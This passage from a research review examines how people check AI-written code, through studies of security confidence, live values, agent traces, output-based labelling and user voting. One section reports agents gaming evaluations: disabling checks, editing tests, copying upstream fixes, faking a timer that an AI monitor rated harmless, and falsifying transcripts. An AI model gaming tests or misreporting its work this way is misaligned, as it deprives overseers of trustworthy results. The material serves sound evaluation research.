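None of the differences in security between the groups was statistically significant. In every group, the average rating was well above the middle of the scale, although the average program failed more than half of the checks. The ratings and checks measure different things, so they can't be subtracted, but a person who knew about three serious holes in a login system would be unlikely to rate it 5 out of 7. The Gemini users were slightly more confident than the others, and their code also scored slightly higher. In 2022, by contrast, assistant users were more confident even though their code was less secure.

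The individual vulnerabilities suggest why people misjudged their programs. Nineteen participants said they had guarded against SQL injection, and only 21% of the programs written without AI, 7% of those written with free Gemini and 14% of those written with paid Gemini were vulnerable to it. Only four mentioned cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended, and more than 90% of the programs in every group were vulnerable to it. Developers seem to protect their code against the attacks they think of, and running the code does not bring the others to mind.

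People still overrate the security of their code, but the evidence that AI assistants make this worse has become weaker. Testers in the 1980s also misjudged how much they had found when looking for ordinary faults without AI.

### When an agent writes the whole change

In these experiments, people used assistants for single functions or small programs. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, watched 14 professional developers work with an agent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in a command-line tool, between November 2025 and January 2026. The researchers deliberately did not mention security in the tasks. In interviews just beforehand, the developers had talked about security, and some had named the kinds of vulnerability relevant to their task. Yet none asked for security in their first prompt, and only two noticed a security problem that the task had not mentioned.

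One of the two saw that the agent's code for updating a user profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending that person's ID. A developer who tested the code by editing their own profile would have seen it work. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and its answer described an attack he had not thought of.

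Several of the remaining developers said they were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. However, the sessions were short and nothing depended on the result. One participant said he would not have accepted the same output in his job. The study also had no comparison group working without AI, so it cannot show that the agent caused the oversights.

Security reminders may help. Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment in which Serafini and colleagues gave developers doctored ChatGPT answers with insecure suggestions, such as an outdated method for protecting passwords. Developers often trusted the suggestions, but they used less of the insecure code when they had security prompts and guidelines.

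Agents also test their own code before they hand it over, and their tests can have the same gap as people's. In the benchmark study *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), more than 70% of the agent-written code that worked correctly had vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit. *SecureVibe* (2026) found that agents whose code worked but was insecure were less than half as likely to have planned and tested effectively for the security risks behind the task. Training a model on security planning and testing, as well as on coding, raised its rate of secure solutions by 6.9 percentage points on one benchmark.

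Newer models may write safer code than the ones in these studies, which date from 2025 or earlier. But if an agent has tested only the behaviour the task asked for, running the code on ordinary inputs will mostly repeat the agent's tests. To learn anything more about security, the reviewer has to try a particular attack, such as a path containing `..` or a request with somebody else's ID.

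## Do run-time values and traces help people judge AI-written code?

The testers of the 1980s often did not notice a wrong output on the screen. A trace might help, because it shows a reviewer the steps that led to the output.

Suppose a function should return the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a string, choosing the pair that comes first in the alphabet if there is a tie. A model's version counts the pairs correctly but, in a tie, returns whichever tied pair comes last in its list of counts.

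| Input | Counts inside the program | Output | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gtagta | gt 2, ta 2, ag 1 | ta | gt |
| tagtag | ta 2, ag 2, gt 1 | ag | ag |
| gtagt | gt 2, ta 1, ag 1 | gt | gt |

For "gtagta" the output is wrong but looks reasonable, since "ta" does occur twice. A reviewer who sees only the output would have to count the pairs by hand to find the problem. For "tagtag" the output happens to be right, so checking it can't reveal the fault, but a reviewer who sees the tie in the trace's counts may wonder how the code handles ties. "gtagt" has no tie, so the trace is no more useful than the output.

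### Values that update as the code changes

Programmers usually see intermediate values by adding print statements or by using a debugger, which lets them pause a program and step through it line by line. Live programming removes most of that work. The editor runs the program in the background, shows the values of variables beside each line, and updates them after every edit.

*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang et al., 2023) tested whether seeing run-time values helps people judge model-written Python. The researchers built an editor called LEAP that used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that was then the largest publicly available model for generating code. When a user previewed a suggestion, LEAP showed the code in the editor with its run-time values beside it.

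Seventeen people took part, 15 of them students. Eight used an editor that showed live values. The other nine used the same editor with a Run button and an output panel instead, and they could add print statements. Everyone did two tasks, with ten minutes and a fixed set of five AI suggestions for each. The letter-pair task used the rule described above, and all five suggestions were wrong. The data task asked for statistics about dogs of different sizes from a table with missing entries, and two of the five suggestions were right.

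Ferdowsi and colleagues counted a validation as successful if the person submitted a correct program, or worked out what was wrong with the code before time ran out. All six failures were in the Run-button group. Three people accepted a wrong program on the letter-pair task, and three ran out of time on the data task before they finished judging the suggestions.

All six failures were in one group, three on each task, and neither task's difference was significant (p = .206 for both). If three of the 17 people were going to fail a task whichever editor they had, random assignment would put all three in the Run-button group about 12% of the time and all three in the other group about 8%.

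Five of the nine people with a Run button failed at least one task, including one who failed both, compared with none of the eight with live values. The same statistical test on these counts gives a p-value of about .03. But the failures include both wrong approvals and time-outs, and a low p-value is weaker evidence when someone chooses the comparison after seeing the results.

Both groups could run the code, so the experiment compares easy and laborious ways of running it. It doesn't test whether running code works better than reading it.

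### How the wrong programs got through

The individual cases are more informative than the totals. On the letter-pair task, the researchers supplied a test input that contained a tie. One of the three people who accepted a wrong program never ran it. The other two each ran only one suggestion on that input and overlooked the tie. Running the other suggestions might have alerted them, because some returned a different pair. One of the two also relied on a comment that described alphabetical tie-breaking, which the code below it did not implement.

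Five of the eight people with live values found the problem by noticing equal counts in the intermediate values. The other three found it by trying their own inputs or reading the code. In the Run-button group, only one person found it through intermediate values. This is decent evidence that people look at values more when looking takes no effort.

The time-outs were also related to the effort of checking suggestions by running them. One person ran several suggestions without adding print statements, so only the one that already ended in a print statement showed any output. Another added a print statement to every suggestion and lost track of which ones looked promising. The third printed pieces of several suggestions to combine them, but did not finish. Nobody approved a faulty program on the data task, so the study's evidence about false approvals is limited to three people and one missing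 rule.

The live values came from running the code, so they were independent of the model's misleading comment and could contradict it. They still depended on the test input. If the model had supplied an input like "gtagt", the live values would not have shown a tie.

Live values also led people to read less. On the data task, the typical participant with live values spent 14% of the time in the panel of suggestions, compared with 30% for the Run-button group (p = .02). The difference on the letter-pair task was smaller and not significant. People with live values also found the data task less demanding and less frustrating. That is a benefit, but someone who reads less is more likely to miss a fault that the chosen input does not trigger. Some participants treated the data task as a one-off that only had to work on the table in front of them, a standard that would be too low for code that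 is about to be added to a project.

Ferdowsi and colleagues limited the study to small, self-contained tasks. Live programming needs a complete, runnable program and a small example input, and a large pull request often has neither.

### What developers look at when they can choose

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) recorded the gaze and editor actions of 28 people, mostly students, as they repaired Java code written by GitHub's Copilot. Sample logs in the paper are dated late 2022, so the model was an early one. The researchers chose prompts that made Copilot produce 12 bugs across three small projects, and participants had 20 minutes for each project.

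Participants ran the code to look at its output about 7.5 times per task, often after adding print statements, and used the debugger about 2.4 times. Tang and colleagues suggest that unfamiliarity with the debugger may explain the difference. Participants wanted to see intermediate values and mostly did the extra work of printing them, like LEAP's Run-button group.

Participants also kept switching their gaze between the code and its comments. Most of the comments were Copilot's prompts, so they were probably checking whether the code matched the prompt. A prompt written by a person is a much better oracle than a model-generated comment about the model's own code, though the two can look alike.

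Some faults were easier to see in the code than in its behaviour. For a task that asked for the path with the lowest total through a grid of numbers, Copilot wrote a series of "if" statements that reproduced the sample answers. Four participants said this confused them, and one worked out that the numbers came from the example output. Anyone who only ran the samples would presumably have seen correct answers.

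The researchers told half of the participants that Copilot had written the code. That group fixed 58% of the bugs, compared with 45% for the group that wasn't told (p = .04), and reported more effort. In the group that wasn't told, 11 of 14 people did not realise that a model had written the code. Participants were fixing bugs and knew that they were there to look for problems, so the study doesn't measure how often either group would have approved faulty code.

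One participant remarked that people debugging their own code repeat the same mistakes, whereas Copilot approaches a problem differently. Some of the faults in the study fit this remark, such as a constructor written to give a lion feathers. Spinellis, however, argues that models make plausible-looking mistakes. A decent automated verifier would likely catch faults as obvious as the feathers, so they are probably rarer among the programs that reach a reviewer today.

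### Newer tools display what the agent did

When an agent writes a whole change, a reviewer can also look at a trace of the agent's work, which records the files it opened, the commands it ran and the edits it made. Unlike a program's run-time values, which show how the code behaves, this trace shows how the agent produced it.

VibeTrace, a tool from November 2026, draws such a record as a branching diagram. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people who had used coding agents ten excerpts from real sessions. For each excerpt, participants answered a multiple-choice question about what the agent had done, where it had gone wrong or why. They got 95% of the questions right with the diagram, taking 44 seconds on average, and 76% right with the agent's ordinary text log, taking 100 seconds on average. Both differences were significant.

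So the layout of a record greatly affects how well people can find things in it. But the researchers who built the tool also wrote the questions, and none of them were about whether the finished code was correct. A reviewer might understand how an agent arrived at a program and still miss a fault in it.

Yan and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents, who doubted agents' summaries of their own work and preferred to see the actions. But the summaries are still tempting to use. One person who tried VibeTrace saw three errors in a run. He opened the first and judged it harmless because the agent's later web searches had worked. He read the other two, then used the summary at the end of the run to find their common cause, a lack of permission to write files. The agent had apparently written that explanation itself.

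Other tools are at an earlier stage. *TraceView* (2026) displays the runs of agents that repair programs, and five computer science researchers gave feedback on its design. *SPARK* (2026), a classroom tool, groups the run-time values of many students' programs so that a teacher can compare them quickly. A similar display might help a reviewer choose among several AI suggestions.

*Towards Actionable Visualization* (2026) argues that AI-written code may need execution traces more than old human-written code does, because it often lacks comments, meaningful names and anyone who knows it well. Feedback from Tang's participants conflicts with part of this, since 11 of the 28 praised the style and readability of Copilot's code. A better argument for traces may be that a model's comments are fluent but sometimes wrong.

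### What people find in the record of a run

In AI evaluation, a transcript is the full record of an agent's run, including the task instructions, the agent's messages, the commands it issued and the responses to those commands. In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published cases from its own tests in which agents passed or tried to pass a task by illegitimate means. Several came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real past bugs in open-source software.

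| What the agent did | What the graded code shows | What the transcript adds |
|---|---|---|
| Commented out a check that the bug was setting off, instead of fixing the bug | The disabled check | The moment when the agent chose to disable it |
| Looked up a newer version of the software, which already contained the fix | An ordinary-looking fix | The download |
| Edited tests to change the expected outputs or skip failures | Nothing, because the scoring system restores the original tests | The edit |

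OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks by removing checks or adding special logic for the tests. A careful reader of the code could have caught these cases without a transcript. The transcript was essential for catching the other two kinds of behaviour CAISI found. OpenAI's o3 solved two tasks with the help of newer code, and several models edited tests, o4-mini most often.

A project's maintainer might not mind a copied fix, since the code may be good, but someone measuring a model's ability or deciding which solutions training should reward would mind a great deal. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to estimate the length of software tasks, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. In one case, the model had extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if detected cheating counted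 as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either number a robust measurement.

METR (2025) released MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts from software and research tasks. Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 of them by hand. In 103 runs, a model had tried, unprompted, to get around the rules of a task. One agent had to make a training script faster while still training the model, but it submitted a link to the original, untrained reference model instead.

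Another agent had to speed up a piece of code, and changed the clock so that the scoring program would measure a thousandth of the real time. The change was a few lines in the solution file, labelled a "performance trick" in a comment. An AI monitor based on o4-mini read the transcript, gave it a suspicion score of zero and described the work as valid optimisation, but a person caught the change.

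### Do two readers see the same thing?

MALT's labels record whether a model attempted a behaviour, and METR acknowledges that this is sometimes open to interpretation. If readers often disagree about such labels, a single reader's label is an unreliable standard for judging anything else.

Agreement between people judging runs of other kinds of agents varies widely. For *Hippo* (2026), two people assessed 200 web-browsing runs that an automatic evaluator had accepted, some of which had succeeded only by luck, and agreed on 195. For *LocalLSTC* (2026), two people labelled 185 runs of agents operating a computer. They could give each run several labels, and they chose exactly the same set for 63% of the runs.

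Raw percentages can overstate how well readers agree, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time by chance. Researchers therefore report kappa, which is 0 if agreement is no better than chance and 1 if it is perfect. Kappa was 0.95 in *Hippo*, but only about 0.40 among four experts who looked for made-up values in long transcripts for *The Collaboration Tax* (2026).

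Online workers did even worse in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), where they looked for manipulation in conversations between agents. In the first part of the task, pairs of workers agreed on 68% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.27. In the second part, they agreed on 76%, but kappa was only 0.14, which implies that they would have agreed on about 72% by chance.

The kind of question probably explains some of this variation, although the readers' training and the transcripts also differed. Two reviewers of a coding agent should easily agree on whether it edited a test file, but they may well disagree about whether a special case in the code is a reasonable shortcut or an attempt to pass the tests without solving the problem.

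### Too long to read

The UK's AI Security Institute generates thousands of transcripts in its evaluations, which can run to dozens of pages each, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. The workers in *Inter-Agent Influence* took 10 to 40 minutes per transcript. At ten minutes each, one person would need 83 hours to read one run of all 498 SWE-bench tasks. Careful labelling takes longer. For *OSReward* (2026), three people independently judged each computer-use run, replaying it step by step and writing down their reasons, and this took roughly 800 hours in total.

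Reading a sample takes less effort but easily misses rare behaviour, as CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns. If five of the 498 transcripts contain cheating, as was the case for o4-mini, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has about a 59% chance of seeing none of them.

CAISI therefore had AI models search the transcripts first, as *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes. Three models scored each transcript, and people then checked the cases flagged as successful cheating. Their review removes false alarms, but they never see a case that all three models missed. METR relied less on AI for MALT, because its staff also searched for suspicious keywords and investigated abnormally high scores.

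Reviewers also need a record that the agent could not alter. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from one incident.

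## Can people judge a program from its outputs without reading it?

Someone who has never programmed can see that three people who pay 33 cents each have not covered a 100-cent bill. Several research groups have built on this by keeping the code in the background, or hiding it completely, and asking people which output is right. Far more people could then review model-written code, and a person who never sees the code can't fall for a plausible-looking line or a misleading comment.

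This works only if the input exposes the fault and is simple enough for a person to work out the right output unaided. Splitting 100 cents among four people does not expose the fault.

### Finding a database on which the candidates disagree

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, describe a system called APEL that finds such inputs for SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They wanted people who don't know SQL to produce training data for models, by identifying the query that correctly answers a request in plain English. APEL works in five steps:

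1. OpenAI's Codex proposes thousands of queries for the request. APEL groups the queries that return the same outputs on 1,000 random databases and keeps the 16 largest groups as candidates. A group's share of the proposals is its starting probability.
2. APEL generates many large random databases (a form of fuzzing) and keeps the one on which the likeliest candidates disagree most usefully.
3. It deletes records at random, 5% at a time, and tries other deletions if the database becomes less informative. The final database has at most 30 records.
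4. A person sees the request, the small database and up to six different outputs in random order, and picks the right output or "none of the above".
5. APEL raises the probabilities of the candidates that return the chosen output and lowers the others.

One request asked for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A candidate query listed the first names of students with cats, then those of students with dogs, and returned the names on both lists. This can fail when two students share a first name, though it sounds right and works on many databases. If Alice Jones has only a dog and Alice Smith has only a cat, "Alice" is on both lists, so the query returns it. A correct query would return nobody, because neither student has both pets.

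Zhong and colleagues argue that even an expert would find it hard to choose between the two queries by reading them. Someone shown an example with just two students and two pets can choose without knowing SQL.

Some faults show up only on a database with specific contents. *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (2026) describes two queries that differ only in whether they keep groups with more than three rows or with at least three. Their outputs differ only if some group has exactly three matching rows, and a random database may not contain such a group. The researchers shrank each database that exposed a difference to see what the difference depended on. They deleted one row at a time and kept a deletion only if the outputs still differed.

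### One round of updating

People sometimes pick the wrong output, so APEL doesn't throw a candidate out after one answer. It uses Bayes' rule:

p_t(s) ∝ p_{t−1}(s) × p(r_t | a_t, s(i_t))

Here p_{t−1}(s) is the probability before question t that candidate s is correct, and p_t(s) is the probability afterwards. The last term is the chance that person a_t would give the answer r_t if s's output on the database i_t were the right one. The ∝ sign means that APEL then rescales the results to add up to 1.

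At first, Zhong and colleagues assumed that a person knows the right output 70% of the time and otherwise picks an option at random. With three options, the person picks the right one 80% of the time (70% plus a third of the remaining 30%) and each wrong one 10% of the time.

Suppose the pet request has three candidates, with invented starting probabilities. The person sees the two Alices and picks "nobody" from the options "Alice", "nobody" and "none of the above".

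| Candidate | Before | Output | Chance of the answer "nobody" | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares lists of first names | 0.60 | Alice | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Looks for one student with both pets | 0.30 | Nobody | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Looks for a student with any two pets | 0.10 | Nobody | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

The products add up to 0.38, and dividing each by 0.38 gives the last column. After one answer, the correct query is more probable than the one the model originally ranked first. The answer doesn't help distinguish the correct query from the one that accepts any two pets, because both returned no students. Including a student with two dogs in the data would distinguish them.

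APEL uses the same formula to choose the database. It measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The uncertainty over the three candidates starts at 1.30 bits. The database with the two Alices reduces it to 0.86, averaged over the answers the person might give. A database on which all three candidates agree would leave it at 1.30, however carefully the person answered.

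A wrong answer does more harm if it supports the query the model already favors. If the person had picked "Alice", the probability of the faulty query would have risen from 60% to 92%. APEL stops questioning a person about a request once a candidate's probability passes 90%, so only somebody else's answers could have corrected the mistake.

### What 11 non-programmers achieved

Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students who had no computer science degree and had never used SQL. After a 12-minute video tutorial, the students worked on 240 requests from Spider, a dataset that pairs requests with queries written by database experts. On average, 2.5 students looked at each request, and each answered 1.84 questions about it. The databases averaged about eight records.

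The table gives the percentage of requests with a correct query, by Spider's own difficulty levels.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's likeliest query | 78 | 65 | 43 | 36 | 59 |
| Non-programmers using APEL | 83 | 80 | 73 | 47 | 75 |
| Original experts | 93 | 78 | 63 | 50 | 75 |
| Requests with a correct candidate | 91 | 91 | 92 | 69 | 88 |

So the students matched the experts and did much better than Codex alone (p < .001). Individually, they picked the right option only 72% of the time. APEL made up for this by combining several answers and estimating each student's reliability from the pattern of agreement. It also started from Codex's guesses, which the experts did not have.

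The comparison with the experts depends on who decided which queries were correct. Two of the researchers worked through all 240 requests using APEL and replaced 61 of the experts' queries. This probably favours APEL, because the mistakes its questions reveal counted against the experts. But the researchers kept the original query whenever a request was ambiguous, and Spider's corresponding author endorsed the corrections.

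Many of the experts' mistakes involved cases a person might forget while writing a query but would notice in an output. One expert's query for the youngest person returned only one name even if two people shared the lowest age. Another, meant to list all singers with their number of concerts, left out singers who had given none. Codex may have copied some of these habits, which the students had never learnt, because each of its prompts included eight of the experts' queries.

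Choosing the database carefully also made a difference. The researchers simulated a person who always answers correctly, treating the experts' queries as correct. APEL reached 91% with databases that had ten records in total per request, and 86% with Spider's own sample databases, which averaged 33,295 records.

Some students found the work boring, and one question required them to add 170,115 and 50,456. Others lost time on ambiguous requests, such as one for the number of Kyle's friends when the database contained two students called Kyle.

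### If every candidate is wrong

For 12% of the requests, none of the 16 candidates was correct. A person could answer "none of the above", but APEL would still return one of the candidates, so even perfect answers could not have raised the result above 88%.

APEL doesn't use the students' comments, so problems they notice can get lost. For example, one request was for the recording company that was founded first, but the database gave founding years only for orchestras. The experts' query returned the company of the oldest orchestra, which looks like an answer. One student noticed the problem and reported it in a comment box.

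APEL's questions also come only from disagreements among the candidates. If all 16 overlook ties for the youngest person, they return the same name on every database, so APEL never asks about ties, even if the user knows what should happen in one. APEL can therefore reveal a mistake only if some of the model's attempts avoid it. An automated verifier built on the same model is also likely to miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

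Newer models should produce a correct candidate more often, but choosing it is still difficult. *Data-aware candidate selection in NL2SQL translation via small separating instances* (Kikot, Shulgin and Xu, 2026) reports that one recent system had a correct query among its top 24 candidates for 84% of the requests in a harder benchmark, but its final choice was correct for only 65%.

### Programmers who approved tests before choosing

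*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik et al., 2024) applies a similar idea to Python. Its system, TiCoder, has a model write several versions of a function and several tests. It runs every test on every version and gives higher scores to tests that split the versions into two groups of similar size, so that either answer from the user removes many of them. A test that all versions pass gets a score of zero, so TiCoder, like APEL, has difficulty with mistakes that all the versions share.

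The researchers tried it with 15 programmers, most of them from universities. Each did three short tasks, using a different assistant for each one. Every task came with five suggestions, four wrong ones by GPT-3.5 and a correct reference solution. The programmers had to say which suggestion, if any, was correct.

| What people did before choosing | Mean correctness | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; they saw all five suggestions | 0.40 | 328 seconds |
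| Said whether two displayed tests should pass | 0.84 | 284 seconds |
| Supplied the expected outputs for two inputs | 0.64 | 254 seconds |

Among the correctness scores, only the difference between 0.84 and 0.40 was statistically significant (p = .001), and none of the differences in time were. People reported significantly less mental effort with either kind of test than with plain suggestions.

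Everyone could see the code and run it, so the experiment doesn't compare running with reading. Some people with plain suggestions ran the code and still made mistakes. On a task about strings with underscores, two people wrote tests, but none exposed the fault in the suggestion they chose. On another task, two people tested only some of the suggestions, after guessing which was right.

Part of the gain came from the workflow rather than from better judgement. TiCoder removed suggestions that conflicted with a person's answers, so people who answered the tests correctly had only three or four of the five left. This would raise a guesser's chance of being right from 20% to between 25% and 33%. That increase is much smaller than the rise from 0.40 to 0.84, but people weren't guessing, so removing suggestions could have helped them more. For example, someone who had narrowed the choice to the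 correct program and one convincing wrong one would be left with the correct program if TiCoder removed the other. Separating the two effects would have required a group that saw the tests but kept all five suggestions.

Removing candidate programs can help even if nobody looks at the code. Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder on a benchmark of 427 short Python problems with a simulated user who always answered correctly. With GPT-4, the top suggestion was right 67% of the time without any questions and 82% of the time after one yes-or-no answer. After five answers, with corrected outputs where necessary, it was right 86% of the time. The highest possible score was 87%, because none of the model's 100 suggestions worked for the remaining problems.

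The simulated user makes TiCoder look better than it would with real people, who make mistakes. Mistakes do more harm in TiCoder than in APEL, because TiCoder deletes a program that contradicts an answer, while APEL only lowers the program's probability. A person who gives a wrong output to TiCoder therefore removes every correct program, and can then be right only by rejecting all the remaining suggestions.

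### The smallest missing number in 1, 2, 4, 6

One task was to write a function that finds the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the right answer is 0.

Everyone who saw a test with the output 0 correctly said that it should pass. When the assistant hid the output and asked people for it, half answered 0 and half answered 3. Only about five people saw each version, so "half" means two or three people.

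Seeing the 0 may have reminded people that the count starts at 0, in which case they understood the task and their approval was informed. Or they may have found the 0 acceptable and moved on. Showing people a 3 instead would distinguish these cases, because only those who understood the task would reject it. The experiment didn't include such a test, and Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might have missed the mistake.

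People did not accept every wrong test. In the underscore task, both displayed tests were wrong. One gave "true" as the correct result for "Hello_world", although the task allowed only lowercase letters. Every participant who saw this test rejected it. When other participants had to supply the answer themselves, one out of five wrongly wrote "true". But the capital letter is easier to spot than the error in the list example, where 3 is a tempting answer.

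Suppose a model displays outputs for 100 questions as tempting as the one about the list, and 20 of the outputs are wrong. If reviewers approve all 80 correct outputs and half of the wrong ones, 10 of the 90 approved outputs are wrong, or 11%, compared with 20% before review. If they approve all of the wrong ones, the figure stays at 20% and their approval adds nothing. Agreement with a displayed output is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer judged independently.

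Hiding the program's output from reviewers only partly solves the problem. If half of reviewers wrongly answer 3 and the program also returns 3, half will agree with a wrong program. Half would also agree with a correct one, so agreement on this question doesn't help show whether the program is correct. Disagreement is still useful because it gives someone a reason to go back to the task description, which nobody would have if everyone accepted the displayed output.

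Other research suggests the same. Anchoring is psychologists' term for the pull of a value that people have already seen. *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022) describes it as the most frequently studied bias in software engineering and notes that it affects experienced people too. That study was about how understandable people find code, though, not whether they think it is correct. Closer to TiCoder, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) looked at how well developers judge model-written assertions, which are checks that a program's output must pass. According to its title, programmers judge them poorly and are overconfident.

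Two years later, TiCoder co-author Shuvendu Lahiri described the experiment as small-scale in *Intent Formalization* (2026) and named moving beyond benchmark problems as an open challenge. He also pointed out that only the user can say whether a specification is right. If a model writes the tests and the user approves them too easily, nobody has really decided what the program should do. *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (2026) describes a planned study of what users contribute when they define and refine tests themselves.

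### Choosing between general rules

APEL also shows people outputs, but it avoids part of this problem. It lists several outputs in random order without showing which one the model ranks highest, so people have no proposed answer to go along with.

*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) takes this further with Socrates, a tool that has people choose between descriptions of behaviour instead of outputs. For example, if a table has several rows for the same user, people choose whether the program should return one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original row. Socrates finds an input condition under which the candidate programs behave differently, groups the programs by what they do, and uses GPT-4o to describe each group in plain English.

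The researchers tested 18 computer science students on these multiple-choice questions and on questions that ask for the right output on a particular input. The students answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and 64.1% of the others (p < .001), in about the same time. The difference in accuracy was small for tables (94% against 87%) and largest for searching and editing photos, where people had to inspect each image and often misidentified or overlooked something in it.

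Multiple choice has a built-in advantage because people who don't know the answer can still guess it. A model also writes the wording, and nobody checks each translation for mistakes. Barnaby and colleagues consider the risk of mistranslation negligible because the underlying conditions are simple.

Their simulations also show a limit of judging by particular inputs. Earlier tools ask the user questions until all the remaining programs give the same outputs on a fixed set of inputs, then pick one. Even with a simulated user who never made a mistake, these tools chose the wrong program in about 23% of tasks on tables and other structured data, and in about 15% of tasks on images. Most of these wrong programs matched the right one on every input in the set but differed on other inputs. Socrates found the right program in all 157 tasks, because an answer about a general rule covers inputs that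 nobody has tried.

### Replacing the person with a model

Some of APEL's successors no longer use a human judge. Kikot and colleagues find a handful of rows on which two queries give different results, then have an AI model read the request and work out the answer from those rows. They take the rows from the real database so that its conventions are preserved. In one example, two queries differed only in whether they searched for "East Bohemia" or "east Bohemia". The real database used the lowercase "e", so only the second query found anything. But rows from the current database can't show how a query will handle a tie if no tie has occurred yet, whereas a random database might contain one.

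Kikot and colleagues call the model's wrong answers the bottleneck of their method. On one request about who owned a credit card, the model answered wrongly 23% or 35% of the time, depending on the format of the rows. They reduce these errors by asking the model three times and taking the majority answer. That works for random slips, but if the model misreads the request the same way each time, the majority will be wrong too. *DPC* (2026) also builds a small database to tell candidate queries apart, but checks them for consistency without asking a person.

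Using a model is cheaper than paying students to do arithmetic, but it removes the only participant whose idea of the right answer did not come from a model. People who want to check a query themselves still have little guidance. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) describes it as an open question how users without SQL training verify generated queries.

### Voting after using the program

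People can use a web page or a game directly, and they may not need a carefully chosen input to form an opinion of it. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a public website where people enter a request and get programs from two anonymous models. The site runs both programs and shows the results at the same time, so that people don't favour the faster model. Users can click around, edit the code and then vote for one program, a tie or "both bad". They can also see the source code, so the votes aren't based on outputs alone.

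The site collected more than 14,000 conversations with ten models over five months of 2025. Zhuo and colleagues based their rankings on the 4,731 votes from conversations in which the code ran and the person made at least two requests.

They argue that people need to run code to judge it reliably, but they had no group of people who only read the code. They did test whether AI judges agree with people's votes more often when they see the results of running the programs, such as screenshots and error messages. The table gives the percentage of votes that five of the 15 judges predicted correctly.

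| AI judge | Code only | Code and execution results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 63.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7 | 66.2 |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3 | 46.8 |
| InternVL3-38B | 55.9 | 48.0 |

Thirteen of the 15 judges improved, and the two InternVL3 models got clearly worse. The judges could choose one program, the other or a tie, so 66% is well above chance. Judges at that level are still far from a reliable substitute for a person.

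The judges are scored on how well they match human votes, so the improvement doesn't show that they got better at recognising correct code. The voters had seen the programs run, and a judge that sees the same screen has more of the information behind their votes. If the voters favoured an attractive page with a hidden fault, a judge that also favoured it would be scored as accurate.

People tested a program's interface for 30 seconds or less in 72% of 5,557 recorded sessions, and for more than two minutes in only 5.5%. In half a minute, a person can notice a blank screen or an ugly layout, but has hardly any time to find out whether a booking form accepts a date in the past.

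The votes were fairly consistent. Two experienced programmers reran the code from 470 of the conversations and voted without seeing the original choices. They agreed with the original voters 80% and 86% of the time, and with each other 83% of the time. But they also judged by using the programs, so they could easily have missed the same hidden faults.

Seeing programs run does not always produce a clear winner either. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reanalysed the votes and found that 41% of the pairs of models were nearly tied, compared with 17.6% on Chatbot Arena, a similar site where people mostly compare written answers. One reason it gives is that people also care about readability, efficiency and design. People may therefore vote for a program because it works, or because it looks better than another program with the same fault.

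## Do tests written by reviewers catch the errors of a model trained to pass simple tests?

APEL and TiCoder chose the inputs that people had to judge. Reviewers who write tests have to choose the inputs themselves, and people tend to choose ordinary ones. If a model was rewarded in training for passing ordinary tests, its remaining mistakes may be the ones that reviewers' tests also miss.

### People mostly test what should work

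Suppose a cinema ticket costs 25 rubles, and everyone in the queue has a single bill of 25, 50 or 100 rubles. The clerk starts with no money. A program should work out whether the clerk can serve everyone in order and give each person the right change. A model's version tracks how much money the clerk has, but not which bills.

| Queue | What happens at the last person | Correct answer | Program's answer |
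|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 50 | The clerk owes 25 and has two 25s. | Yes | Yes |
| 25, 100 | The clerk owes 75 and has 25. | No | No |
| 25, 50, 50 | The clerk owes 25 but has only a 50. | No | Yes |

A reviewer could easily stop after the first two tests, since they cover both possible answers and come straight from the description. A reviewer who asks how the program might go wrong is more likely to think of the third.

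Positive test bias is the tendency to choose tests that confirm a program works over tests that might show it doesn't. *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which people with different levels of expertise tested software against its specification. Participants tended to test only behavior that the specification explicitly described. Greater expertise and a more complete specification reduced this tendency but did not eliminate it.

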